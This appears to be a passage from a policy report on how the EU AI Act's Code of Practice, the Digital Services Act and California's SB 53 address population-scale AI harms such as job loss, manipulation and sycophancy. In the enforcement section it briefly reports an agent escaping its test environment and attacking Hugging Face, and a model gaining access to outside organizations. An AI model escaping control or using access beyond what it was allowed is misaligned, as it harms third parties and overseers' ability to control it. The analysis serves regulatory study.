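The longer of the Code's two lists of risks covers five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power. Signatories must draw on these examples, but they decide for themselves which risks are systemic for a given model.

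The short list contains four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Weapons of mass destruction:** the model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or contributes to an accident.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers.

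Harmful manipulation is the closest of the four risks to the harms this report has examined. It clearly covers a campaign that instructs a chatbot to persuade voters, as in the persuasion experiments. It fits less well when a popular assistant leans slightly to one political side without anyone having planned it, because such a distortion is hardly strategic.

The short list was longer in the first draft, from November 2024, which had six risks, including large-scale discrimination. The third draft, from March 2025, had only four. Röttger and colleagues note that the drafters shortened the list to concentrate on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. The drafters moved discrimination and harm to democratic processes onto a list of risks for "potential consideration".

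The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) objected that this left out harms to fundamental rights that don't come from a model being more advanced than its rivals (*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark*, 2025). In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups warned that developers could withhold information about optional risks from companies building on their models by arguing that they had never selected those risks. The AI company Hugging Face also objected to the list, as it had since the first draft (*EU AI Act*).

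The chairs who led the drafting defended the narrow focus in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's copy of the final text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They argued that the core of the legal definition concerns frontier capabilities, and they wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. Röttger and colleagues note that including risks from reach could burden more companies, draw attention away from what some people see as the most critical dangers, and make the rules more politically contentious. They add that regulators would need experts on social harms as well as on security.

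On the other side, Röttger and colleagues point out that harms from reach arise from ordinary use and are almost certainly happening already, whereas experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic risks are. They accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether modest harms that already affect millions of people should be subject to the same legal requirements as disasters that might never happen.

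The final Code is a compromise. Signatories must consider the longer list, which they could arguably ignore under the third draft, but they can still conclude that a risk to economic security isn't systemic. The words "specific to" in the definition of systemic risk give them a fairly strong argument for that conclusion.

### Junior hiring under the Code's procedure

Under the Code, a developer about to release an agent that can do most of a junior accountant's tasks would have to go through six steps.

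**Identifying the risk.** The developer looks for risks to economic security, among other things. The Code doesn't define this term, which could mean people's livelihoods or a country's ability to withstand economic pressure. If the developer decides that the term covers jobs, it has to judge whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models. Rapid progress on the Remote Labor Index suggests that part of the risk is, but cheaper and older models can do plenty of bookkeeping. The developer could reasonably stop here. If it continues, it writes a scenario, such as accounting firms adopting the agent and no longer hiring trainees.

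Under the Code, assessing a model includes gathering model-independent information, which is evidence that isn't tied to one model, such as research literature, market analyses, incident databases, forecasts, and interviews or surveys. Payroll studies and exposure scores would qualify. The Code therefore requires an assessment of each model but doesn't expect developers to base it only on tests of that model.

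**Evaluating the model.** The developer could test the agent on accounting tasks like those in GDPval. The evaluation has to match the model's expected use, including the software and tools around it, so a test in a bare chat window would not be enough.

The developer models the risk by describing how the agent could lead to fewer jobs, then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. To make that estimate, it would need to know how many firms will adopt the agent and how much more accounting their clients will buy. However, the Code doesn't require a number, and an estimate can be as simple as "moderate".

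The developer also has to decide whether to count all the harm that occurs through its model or only the harm the model adds, which could be far smaller. The Code refers to risks "stemming from the model" without specifying which of the two it means.

The Code's examples of monitoring after release include collecting users' feedback, talking to people the model affects, and analyzing logs in ways that protect privacy. Logs could show that firms are handing over whole tasks to the agent, but the developer would need the firms' employment records to find out whether they had stopped hiring trainees.

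To decide whether a risk is acceptable under Measure 4.1, signatories normally define tiers of risk based on what the model can do. A tier might begin when the agent completes 80% of a junior accountant's tasks without correction. Evaluators can measure this, but the agent could reach that level without any firm cutting a job, or stay below it while firms stopped hiring because they expected a better version soon.

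Measure 4.1 allows other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, except for the four risks that everyone must assess. The developer might decide that the risk is unacceptable if junior employment at its customers falls by 5 percentage points more in a year than at similar firms that don't use AI. If changes in junior employment had a standard deviation of 20 points across firms, as in the earlier example, about 250 firms in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. A large developer has enough customers for this, but it would still have to get their employment data and account for any other differences between firms that choose to adopt AI and those that don't.

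A developer that finds a risk unacceptable must reduce it before going ahead, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model. The Code's examples of safety measures include filtering training data, teaching a model to refuse requests and giving vetted users access first. None of these suits this case well. An accounting agent that refused to do accounts would lose its customers to a rival.

A rule that applied to every developer would prevent such switching. The Code encourages developers to share evaluation methods and lets them draw on joint forecasts of when their models will reach the next tier, but it doesn't require them to assess the combined effect of their models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives each signatory's reports and is better placed to assess that effect than any one company.

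### Reach and the "similarly safe" rule

The Code takes account of a model's reach. Its list of possible sources of risk includes the number of business users and end users, and interactions with other AI models. Developers must also update their reports to the AI Office if a change in how people use a model seriously undermines their case that its risks are acceptable.

Röttger and colleagues propose measuring a model's reach by counting the people who interact with it directly each month. Companies that offer the model would report their figures, and the regulator would add them up. The researchers advise against surveys because most people know that they use ChatGPT but not which version of which model is answering them. A count based only on developers' own records could be far too low. If a tutoring company serves 2 million pupils through one account with the developer, the developer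 may see a single user, so the tutoring company would have to report too.

Röttger and colleagues leave out people who encounter a model's output without using the model, since counting them would include nearly everyone online. They also exclude labor market disruption, because it comes from the use of AI in general and the Act regulates specific models. These limits are sensible for measuring one model's reach, but they leave out job applicants who lose an opening to an AI they never use.

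A shortcut in the Code could miss harm that grows with total use. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model, the developer can skip some duties for it, such as outside evaluation. The new model has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on simple benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences.
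3. There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

Suppose the reference model has 5 million users who each have 20 conversations a month, and one conversation in 10,000 goes badly. That makes 10,000 bad conversations a month. Now suppose a new model with identical scores and the same failure rate becomes the default in an app with 500 million users. If they use it equally often, a million conversations a month go badly.

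The two models would score the same on the benchmarks. The developer should still notice the problem under the last part of the third condition, because a hundredfold increase in use is a reasonable ground to expect more harm. But this depends on the developer's judgment, and the equal scores could falsely reassure the developer.

The rule has a greater weakness when harm comes from many models together. If ten companies each release a model that writes 6% of all cover letters, the models together write 60%, which is past the point at which employers in the earlier example stop reading letters. Each model might still be as safe as its reference model, and each developer might not know how many letters the other companies' models were writing.

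A fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy could also be missed. The benchmarks in the second condition measure capabilities, not tendencies such as sycophancy. The third condition covers differences in tendencies, but only known ones, and OpenAI had no launch test that would have revealed this one. The update came before the Code existed, but under the Code, the testers' feeling that the model was "off" might have counted as a reasonable ground for concern if the company had taken it seriously.

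Capability thresholds create a similar gap. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), in another study for the Commission's research center, recommend reserving the most expensive safety evaluations for models that are above a capability threshold or intended for high-risk uses. This would save money, but a widely used companion chatbot of ordinary ability might fall into neither group.

### Serious incidents

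Signatories must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm.

| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
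| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report has to give the incident's start and end dates, the people harmed, the chain of events and the model involved. A developer could provide all of this if a family sent it a chat log in which its model encouraged a suicide. A gradual fall in junior hiring would probably never lead to a report, because it fits none of the four categories and has no clear beginning.

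Harm that shows up only in statistics is harder to classify. If an A/B test showed that a chatbot's new version caused more delusions than the old one, the developer would have good evidence that the new version had seriously harmed some users, but wouldn't know which ones. The Code doesn't specify whether this would count as one incident, thousands or none. But it requires developers to report any patterns in their monitoring data that seem connected to an incident, so one well-documented case could bring the wider pattern to the regulator's attention.

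### What developers assess and publish

Developers' own safety frameworks have mostly dealt with sudden, severe harms. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a main risk. A main risk had to meet several criteria, including that its severe harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow loss of jobs or public trust would not easily meet that criterion. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

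Companies' published reports on individual models cover more than their frameworks do. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 included tests for sycophancy, and Anthropic has reported how evenly its models treat opposing political views. These tests measure a model's traits rather than harm across a population, and a poor score doesn't normally block a release under the companies' frameworks.

Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer has considered the other risks. Signatories must tell the AI Office how they decided which risks were systemic, but they need to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer could give the AI Office a page on economic security and publish nothing about it.

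### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency.

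The Commission can also test models itself, order a company to restrict or recall one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine companies for incomplete or misleading answers too. The Commission could demand usage data that companies have never published, which could help outsiders learn more about population-scale harms.

So far, though, public attention has been on sudden incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI about an agent that escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and to Anthropic about a model that gained access to three outside organizations. The companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. The requests also covered how the companies monitor the use of their models, the topic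 most relevant to gradual harm.

Even these cases are legally uncertain. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them, and Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend. In a case about junior hiring, the Commission would also find it much harder to argue that the model was responsible.

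### Platforms in Europe and single incidents in California

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, puts a similar duty on services instead of models. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks every year, including risks to elections, public health, children and mental well-being. The risks don't have to be specific to advanced technology. The assessment covers a service's design and how people use it, so it can include a chatbot's memory or notifications as well as its model. Independent auditors check compliance each year, and approved researchers can request data.

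Assessing each service suits harms that depend on reach, because the company running a service knows how many people use it and can test changes on some of them. But the law was written for services that spread users' content or search the web, and it is unclear how far it covers a private conversation with a chatbot. The easiest part of ChatGPT to include is its search feature, for which OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users in 2025. The law does not list job losses among the risks. Assessing one service at a time also doesn't solve the problem of shared harm, since several platforms may contribute to the same decline in trust.

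California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is much narrower. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few specific things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

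Under this definition, 60 deaths in one attack could qualify, but 60 suicides after 60 separate conversations with the same chatbot could not. No number of lost jobs would qualify either. The narrow definition makes the law easier to apply, because a developer doesn't have to add up small harms or work out how much it contributed to a change in society. It also lets a developer comply fully without considering most harms from everyday use.
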